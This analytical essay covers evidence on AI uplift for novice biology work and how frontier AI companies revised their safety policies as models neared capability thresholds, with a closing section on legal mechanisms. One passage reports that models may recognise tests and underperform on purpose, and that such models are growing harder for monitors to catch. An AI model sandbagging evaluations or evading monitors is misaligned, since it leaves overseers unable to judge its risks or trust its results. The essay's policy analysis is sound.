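The largest such trial found no clear effect. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, were switched off.

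Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them biology or told them which materials to pick from the inventory. They attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that nobody would make anything dangerous. The people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

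Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The researchers had sized the trial assuming that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would succeed. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

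To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The upper limit is probably the most useful number in the study because it makes a very large effect unlikely.

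There were other hints that the AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, calls the overall pattern a positive trend. But the results at the 22 steps are not independent, since a person who never starts a task also misses every later step in it. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

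Karnofsky's threshold required a novice to have a better than 10 percent chance of success. Four successes out of 77 are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 13 percent, so the trial could not show whether the models met that threshold, even for its own harmless tasks. These tasks were easier than making a weapon in some ways, because participants got an equipped laboratory and all the materials. But the participants had only 156 hours, while Karnofsky's imagined attacker has six months.

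The result still surprised people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected forecasts from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was a 12 percent success rate with the internet and 27 percent with AI. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 percent.

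One explanation is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that text cannot teach, in which case better models would not help much. Another is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks and found evidence for the second explanation.

The trial's DNA assembly task begins with choosing the right fragments from a set. People do this at a computer, so AI should be good at it. The original analysis credited 56 people with requesting the right fragments, and only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the laboratory work was the obstacle. But many had also requested wrong fragments and then used those. Only 29 made their last attempt with fragments and a method that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41 percent, compared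 with 21 percent among the 56. The higher figure probably overstates how well everyone else would have done, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the participants back. The trial's reassuring result therefore applies to models that developers have since replaced.

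### Why a low score says more than a high one

A model that does badly on virology questions probably cannot guide a novice through making a weapon. Doing well on them doesn't prove that a model can, because plenty of models could know the answers and still be no help to someone doing the lab work.

Some made-up numbers show how lopsided this is. Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that 98 percent of dangerous models would pass the quiz, and that 60 percent of harmless ones would pass too. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

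(0.10 × 0.02) ÷ (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.6 percent.

If it passes, the chance rises to

(0.10 × 0.98) ÷ (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 15 percent.

Failing the test cuts the risk to less than a tenth of what it was, while passing raises it by only half. As models improve, more harmless ones pass, and once 95 percent of them do, a pass leaves the risk at about 10 percent, where it started.

Until recently, companies could point out that their models did worse than experts on biology questions, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's designers. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and models now outperform experts on most such tests.

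In February 2026, Anthropic described the result as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low, but those passes weren't a strong argument that the risk was high either. The company had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" to find out more, but the results remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic does not name the trial, but it is very likely the one published six days earlier by Hong and colleagues, who thank several Anthropic staff for their help.

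Anthropic put its stricter safeguards in place in May 2025, a month before the trial's first session, because it could not tell whether its models had crossed the threshold. That protected its own models, but the company found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking competitors or governments to do the same. It gave this as one reason for rewriting its policy.

The delay will be hard to remove. According to METR's post, four new frontier models launched while the trial was running. A company typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but the trial took four people more than a year to set up and run. It cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million the post gives for one well-known set of biology questions, so the main shortage is of people who know how to organise such experiments, rather than of money. Adding another model is fairly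 easy once the participants are in place.

### How a test can miss a dangerous ability

A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's best performance. Karnofsky warns that a model may seem to lack an ability and then show it when given a different prompt, extra training or more tools. Developers who take this seriously give skilled researchers time to find out how much the model can do.

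The same problem arises when the test measures people using a model. In the wet-lab trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although pictures of a failing experiment might have helped the model to diagnose it. Some participants barely used the AI. More practised users might not have done much better, since Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how heavily people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells. Knowing what to ask may matter more than how often people ask. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts less well than 2026 models do, so a novice today may need less skill to get good advice.

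A model can also become more capable after the test. METR's post notes that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a released model more useful. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems with specialised training in biology make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, and say their own results should not be used as a worst-case estimate. A developer that tests a model only once, before release, will miss these improvements.

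Finally, models that recognise a test and do badly on purpose may be getting harder to catch. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening in the models the institute tests before release.

All these problems weaken the evidence from a failed test, which was the only strong evidence a quiz could provide. In the earlier example, if poor testing causes 20 percent of dangerous models to fail the quiz instead of 2 percent, a model that fails still has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. Whether 5 percent is low enough depends on how much harm could result from treating a dangerous model as safe.

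### How sure to be before acting

Let p be the probability that a particular model is dangerous. If the developer adds safeguards and the model turns out to be harmless, it has wasted their cost, C. If it leaves them out and the model is dangerous, the loss is H, which here means the harm the safeguards would have prevented minus what they would have cost. The expected loss from adding safeguards is then (1 − p) × C, and the expected loss from leaving them out is p × H. Adding them is better when

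p × H > (1 − p) × C,

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + H).

If C is 1 and H is 50, the cutoff is 1/51, or about 2 percent. The developer should add safeguards even to a model that is 97 percent likely to be harmless. A failed quiz justifies skipping the safeguards if it leaves a 0.6 percent chance of danger, but not if it leaves a 5 percent chance.

People who agree on the threshold, and even on the test results, can disagree about this cutoff because H depends on how likely anyone is to misuse the model, which a capability test does not measure. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely humans were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

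To see how that affects the cutoff, suppose that a model past the threshold would double each forecaster's estimate for the year. The median forecaster roughly doubled their estimate in response to a hypothetical trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Suppose also that an outbreak costs $1 trillion, and that safeguards costing $40 million would remove all the added risk.

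| Forecaster's estimate of outbreak risk | Expected harm prevented | H, after subtracting $40 million | Add safeguards if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (lower quartile) | $50 million | $10 million | 80% |
| 0.3% (median) | $3 billion | $2.96 billion | 1.3% |
| 1% (upper quartile) | $10 billion | $9.96 billion | 0.4% |

The $40 million figure is invented, and $1 trillion is only the bottom of the range that the forecasters considered. But the table shows that two reasonable people could read the same trial report, agree that a model had a 10 percent chance of being past the threshold, and still disagree about what to do. Writing the threshold more precisely would not help them. Better evidence might, since the forecasters' answers moved noticeably closer together after they had seen the trial's results and one another's estimates.

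C is also open to dispute. Anthropic says it introduced its safeguards against biological misuse at reasonable cost to the company. But filters sometimes block legitimate questions from scientists, and in its post, METR expects this to do more harm as models become more useful for research.

### Proof of danger or proof of safety

A rule has to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive. It can require safeguards only when someone has shown that a model is dangerous, or as soon as the developer can no longer show that it is safe.

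Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Under the rule that waits for proof of danger, each model goes through a trial as sensitive as the wet-lab one. Say that a dangerous model is one that doubles a novice's odds of success. The trial would detect 36 of the 100, and at the usual statistical standard it would wrongly flag about 5 percent of the 900 harmless ones. Under the rule that demands proof of safety, a model avoids safeguards only by failing the quiz, with the pass rates from the first example. Leaving aside the cost of the tests:

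| Rule | Harmless models given safeguards | Dangerous models missed | Total loss if C = 1 and H = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act when danger is shown | 45 | 64 | 3,245 |
| Act when safety can no longer be shown | 540 | 2 | 640 |

Requiring proof of safety produces twelve times as many false alarms as waiting for proof of danger, but it is still a much better rule for these values of H and C. Waiting for proof of danger would be better only if H were less than about eight times C.

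The case for precaution weakens as the quiz gets easier for models to pass. If 95 percent of harmless models pass, false alarms rise to 855, and the rule requires safeguards for nearly every model. That may be acceptable if the safeguards are cheap, but not if they are expensive. If C were 10 instead of 1, the precautionary rule would lose 8,650 and the other rule would lose 3,650.

Harder tests that some models still fail would bring false alarms back down. METR's post proposes a compromise along these lines, in which developers keep running quick tests on every model and researchers run full trials about twice a year to check how informative the quick tests are. Developers would build and try out their safeguards before any trial showed a need for them, so that they would not face months of engineering work after a bad result.

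The post limits this proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. If a company runs a model on its own servers and a trial later shows it is dangerous, the company can tighten the filters and limit the loss to what happened in the meantime. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back. H is therefore larger for an open model, so the same inconclusive test result can justify releasing a model through a company's own service but not publishing its weights.

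## What companies did when their own thresholds came near

By 2025, several companies had models that they could no longer show to be below their own thresholds. They added the promised safeguards where these were practical and released the models, but Anthropic withdrew its promise of safeguards that could have stopped work for years.

### Biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its level 3 safeguards switched on because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the biological threshold. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers that checked users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic also tightened its protection against theft of the model's weights. It announced no delay to the release.

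Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, believes the company would not have made its models this hard to jailbreak without it. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because the policy pressured them to. Deploying them took help from many teams with other priorities, who had to keep the classifiers inexpensive to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure that partner companies ran the same classifiers. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort, which makes his account more believable.

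Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy as level 3 approached. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the promised sixfold buffer. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold figure. In March 2025, it gave up its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Two months later, it was using level 3 safeguards, and level 4 was still largely undefined.

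Anthropic also narrowed its level 3 security standard in May 2025, the month the company had to meet it. The standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. That is a decent argument, but the timing makes it hard to know how much it influenced the decision.

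OpenAI took similar precautions. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's models were approaching the "High" level for biology in June 2025, and the company set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. The next month it released ChatGPT agent with the safeguards for that level, although it had no firm evidence that the model had reached the level.

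Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which it sets below the dangerous level as a buffer. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattack, and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the one for chemical and biological weapons. The company sped up its work on safeguards and released both models.

### Cyberattack

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

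OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed longer delays. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also introduced monitoring that used about 20 percent as much computing as the work it covered. If the monitors raised a top-priority alert, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

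This is the clearest example of a company slowing its training as a threshold came near, but the threshold was only part of the reason. OpenAI also cited the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, and it had paused some research immediately after that incident. Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI would have slowed down based on the test results alone.

OpenAI was also still working out what it had to do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the company's 2025 policy did not yet specify how it would respond to Critical abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the policy again by the time of the August announcement.

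OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra within five weeks of the first warning and called it the company's first model to reach the Critical level (OpenAI, 2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists safeguards that include stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model. Under its 2023 policy, OpenAI could have released Astra only if safeguards had brought the risk rating down two levels, to "medium". In the April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI instead promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it decides what is sufficient.

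Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic's earlier policy listed hacking only as an ability under "active assessment". The February 2026 version removed that listing, and the policy still had no cyber threshold in July, three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

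### Automated AI research

In 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to publish an "affirmative case" explaining the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them. The higher threshold was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress.

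On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, which it had already released, was below the lower threshold. But it admitted that ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it released Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, it abolished the lower threshold and the requirement to make an affirmative case.

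The report was a sensible response to doubt. Still, Anthropic removed a threshold just as it was losing the ability to say its models were below that threshold.

Anthropic has since had trouble defining its remaining threshold. In February, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. By July, under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold was crossed if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seemed likely to lead to further acceleration.

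Suppose that training compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one, which is a gain of

9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Anthropic compares progress with both the pace it would expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. The second comparison matters if progress would otherwise have slowed. If people working alone would now manage only a threefold gain, but AI keeps it at ninefold, then AI has doubled the speed, since a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row. Yet the threshold isn't crossed, because ninefold is no faster than the old pace. Anthropic considered this case and accepted the result, because steady progress is not a sign of a runaway process. That reasoning is fair, but a company in that position would depend heavily on AI for its research, and some of the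 danger comes from that dependence.

OpenAI's equivalent threshold seems worse. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the company for waiting to act until AI has made progress between model generations five times faster for several months, by which time about three years' worth of progress could have accumulated. It also found that OpenAI used external evaluators for every category in GPT-5.5's system card, the safety document published with the model, except self-improvement. It proposes a halt when a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. That limit may be in the wrong place, but people outside OpenAI could tell when a model had reached it.

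### What Anthropic promised, and what replaced it

Before February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began with a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic would have to delay a model if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include that promise.

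The new policy includes a table that lists, for each capability threshold, what Anthropic will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Making that argument would probably require security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves. For the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its level 3 ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

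Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as intended). The policy describes these as public goals and "not hard commitments". One is to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for misconduct by people or models. A third was to launch research projects on security. By April, Anthropic had launched them and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it failed to reach them.

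Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that assesses the risks its models pose with safeguards in place and explains whether the models' benefits justify those risks. The reports cover public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high but goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of it anyway, it must make that argument openly and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission.

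Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The company was already running trial reviews in February, although the policy did not yet require them for its models. Since late April, the trust has been able to request a review of any risk report, which is an improvement.

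### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of the policy sets out three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Condition | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Require a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", along the lines of its industry recommendations. Delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
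| Rivals have strong safety measures | It has "strong evidence" that all competitors who have, or will soon have, a highly capable frontier model can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk | For its own highly capable frontier models, meet or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell. Delay development and deployment until it can |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard reduces the main risks significantly better than its own, and that it could adopt the safeguard at comparable or lower effort or cost | Make a "significant effort" to match or exceed that standard, but "not necessarily delay" |

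"Highly capable" means past the automated-research threshold, so Anthropic no longer says it will delay a model just for crossing a biological threshold. Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to maintain the protections it still promises unconditionally.

The appendix imposes no delay in a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the situation people worry about most. Nor does it impose one if the rivals are careful but Anthropic can't confirm it. Suppose there are three close rivals, each with a 70 percent chance of being careful, and Anthropic has a 50 percent chance of getting strong evidence about any careful one. If these chances are independent, all three are careful 34 percent of the time, but Anthropic has to match them only

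(0.7 × 0.5)<sup>3</sup> = 4 percent

of the time. The numbers are invented, but Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

Version 3.4 keeps all three situations. Since April, the appendix has also stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, which any company could already do even without a policy, and that Anthropic would "strongly consider" doing so.

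### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous; the biological tests, for example, were inconclusive. Second, governments had done little, and their attention had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, no company could meet the higher requirements alone. A RAND report had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

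The reasoning behind all this was that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the old rule was distorting the company's judgement. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build protection against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as disruptive. Declaring a threshold crossed would have badly damaged the company, with little obvious benefit to the public. Staff therefore felt pressure to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky felt this pressure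 too, but doesn't think staff made unreasonable decisions.

This is a serious problem for any company that judges its own models. In the previous section's first example, cheap safeguards were worth adding once the chance of danger exceeded 2 percent. If they cost 25 times as much, the cutoff would rise to 49 percent. A company can therefore reasonably act on slight doubt when safeguards are cheap but want much better evidence of danger before it accepts an expensive delay. The company also bears the whole cost of the delay but only part of the harm, so its own cutoff will be higher still.

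Removing the duty to delay reduces the pressure, and so would giving the decision to someone else. Anthropic's policy says that, for the industry as a whole, the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

### Clauses that release a company from its promise

The old policy had exceptions too. According to Williams and Freund, in 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In 2024 it broadened the exception so that it could also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government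 to regulate.

OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a comparable one.

Before its 2026 revision, Anthropic's policy promised strong safeguards but let the company lower them if rivals did not follow. Anthropic now promises weaker safeguards and will raise them if it has a clear lead or its rivals do the same. Both policies might lead to the same decision in a given race, but the old one required Anthropic to take a conspicuous and embarrassing step before lowering its safeguards, while the same choice may now appear as a few paragraphs in a risk report.

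Such exceptions are hard to avoid in a voluntary policy, since few companies will agree to fall behind a less careful competitor. But if every leading developer's policy includes one, a single careless company can release all the others from their commitments.

### Was it ever a commitment?

Many critics think a promise was never a commitment if its author could rewrite it. The blogger thezvi makes the fullest version of this case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which collects statements from both sides. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a sceptic that the conditions under which the company had committed to pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". The policy's text always allowed revisions, but Habryka says employees often dismissed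 people who warned that Anthropic would revise it to avoid a pause.

Other people may have acted on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argues that Anthropic used it to recruit staff who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider hard regulation. If so, the policy may have done some harm even though Anthropic never violated its literal terms.

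Defenders reply that a voluntary pause was never the main goal. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, says the commitments were meant to make companies build safeguards urgently, try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks. There is evidence that the first two aims were met. Anthropic built its classifiers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies like Anthropic's within months, and California, New York and the EU began requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic admits that the effort to build agreement about the risks mostly failed.

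Karnofsky's account of the aims is consistent with METR's original escape clause, but it does not explain why so many people, including employees, understood the policy differently. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, concedes that colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and calls this "pretty poor judgement". Thomas says staff could see early discussion of a policy like the new one by January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic announced it.

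The two sides disagree less about what Anthropic should do now than about whether it should face consequences for retreating. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks dropping it was right, and thezvi prefers an open retreat to a quiet one just before a release. But both object to the idea that Anthropic should be able to retreat without consequences. Karnofsky complains that people treat any loosening of these policies as dishonourable, which makes mistakes hard to fix. But if everyone accepted revisions as routine, companies would no longer face the embarrassment that enforces a voluntary policy.

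Chris Painter of METR raised a different worry in a TIME interview quoted by thezvi. He said that without clear thresholds that can halt development, danger could rise gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm. Risk reports don't really solve this, because a long report can describe a somewhat higher risk than the last one without requiring anyone to stop.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favorably. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reporting. Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. But they had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they would rather it be honest about this than make a promise it would not keep. They also value the reports on internal models, and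 note that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place. Their verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how its competitors respond.

One of their criticisms is hard to answer. If competition prevents a responsible company from acting alone, that company should press hard for rules that bind everyone, and in early 2026 Anthropic seemed to be doing less than its own argument required. Amodei called for binding law that June.

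### Which duties held

| Duty | What happened | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misuse filters for biology | In place since May 2025 | Staff time, computing and some blocked legitimate requests |
| OpenAI: safeguards at the High level for biology | In place since 2025 | No announced delay |
| OpenAI: safeguards before releasing a Critical cyber model | Specified as the threshold came near; release within five weeks | A two-week training pause, a large run on hold, and monitoring at about 20 percent of the computing it covered |
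| Anthropic: define each level's tests before building models at the level below | Dropped in March 2025 | Research on tests for models that did not exist |
| Anthropic: affirmative case at the lower AI research threshold | Dropped in February 2026 | Probably modest, since the company had just written a similar report |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind, including security against states | Dropped in February 2026 | Possibly years of delay |

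The risk of falling behind competitors explains most of this. The duties that held took money, computing or weeks of work, and Anthropic could meet them without falling behind. Anthropic dropped the duty to pause, which could have put it behind, before any model triggered it. The affirmative case is an exception, because Anthropic dropped it even though it seemed to require little. The difficulty there was deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold.

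The companies' record is better judged by whether a duty written in advance still had the same content when a model reached the threshold than by counting broken promises, which misses the promises that companies revised. Apart from the lapses it disclosed in 2024, Anthropic retreated only by revising its policy, under a procedure the policy allowed. OpenAI likewise replaced its "medium" limit more than a year before it had a Critical model to release. Judged by whether the duties kept their content, Anthropic's biological filters did well, but the duties meant for more dangerous models did badly.

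## How a law can tighten without a new vote

A developer cannot repeal a statute the way Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause, which it had written itself. But someone still has to establish that a model has met the statute's condition, and if the law gives this job to the wrong person, its rules may never tighten.

### Who acts when the condition is met

A self-executing rule takes effect once its condition is met, without any official having to act. A legislature can instead set the duty in advance but have it take effect only after an agency finds that the condition has been met. Or it can ask to be warned when the condition is met, and then vote again.

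The EU AI Act contains a small self-executing rule. Once a developer's training run passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or the developer knows that it will, the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. This works because the condition is a number. If the condition were instead that a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, each developer would have to judge its own model, and a court could later disagree.

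That is why most serious proposals involve an agency. American courts have accepted this design since the nineteenth century, mostly in cases about tariffs. The Tariff Act of 1890 let in sugar, coffee, tea and hides duty-free. If the President found that an exporting country was charging unreasonable duties on American goods, he had to suspend the exemption for that country, and rates already written in the Act would apply. Importers objected that Congress had given away its power to legislate. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Congress had made the law and the President's job was only to "ascertain and declare the event" that brought it into effect.

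The Supreme Court went further in *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928). Congress had told the President to adjust tariffs, by up to 50 percent in either direction, to offset the difference between American and foreign production costs. President Coolidge used this power to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The President was setting the size of the duty as well as declaring that the condition for changing it had been met. The Court still approved, because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. 1935 is the only year in which the Court has struck down federal laws for lacking such a principle.

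An AI law modelled on *Field* would list the safeguards and have an agency determine when a model had crossed the threshold. One modelled on *Hampton* would also let the agency decide how strong the safeguards had to be. Either should survive in court, but Congress would be wise to explicitly grant any power to halt a model, because in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court refused to read a power of great economic importance into vague wording.

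The Constitution also limits who can make the finding. Congress cannot let one chamber cancel an agency's decision. Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), it cannot give executive decisions to an official whom it can remove. It also cannot give binding power to a private body that no agency supervises, which matters for several 2026 proposals that rely on private evaluators.

The EU gives its executive, the Commission, more discretion. A developer whose model passes the compute threshold may argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. It can change the compute threshold itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states'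 governments object within a few months. The EU can therefore tighten its rule, or loosen it as France and Germany wanted, without passing a new law.

### What existing laws restrict

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not forbid the release of any model, however dangerous.

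This creates an implicit conditional restriction, because a developer whose framework promises to hold back a dangerous model must do so. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which the law allowed. From 2027, a state department will send the legislature annual recommendations for updating the law's definitions, but the legislature must vote to change them.

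New York came closer to restricting deployment. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped that ban and followed California's approach, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law and describes all three laws as being about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

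Under the EU AI Act, if the European Commission evaluates a model and has serious, substantiated concerns about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Act leaves the Commission to judge how much danger is too much.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define levels of risk and promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is an if-then commitment overseen by a regulator, but each company still sets its own thresholds. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

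### Restriction without a published condition

In 2026, the US executive branch acted without waiting for Congress and without fixing a condition in advance. In early June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, which Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as voluntary. In August, the White House finalised a framework for testing the models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released it to the public.

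By December, the arrangement looked much like a licence. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three bills in Congress. One would require developers to get official approval before releasing an advanced model, which they said would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. They also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

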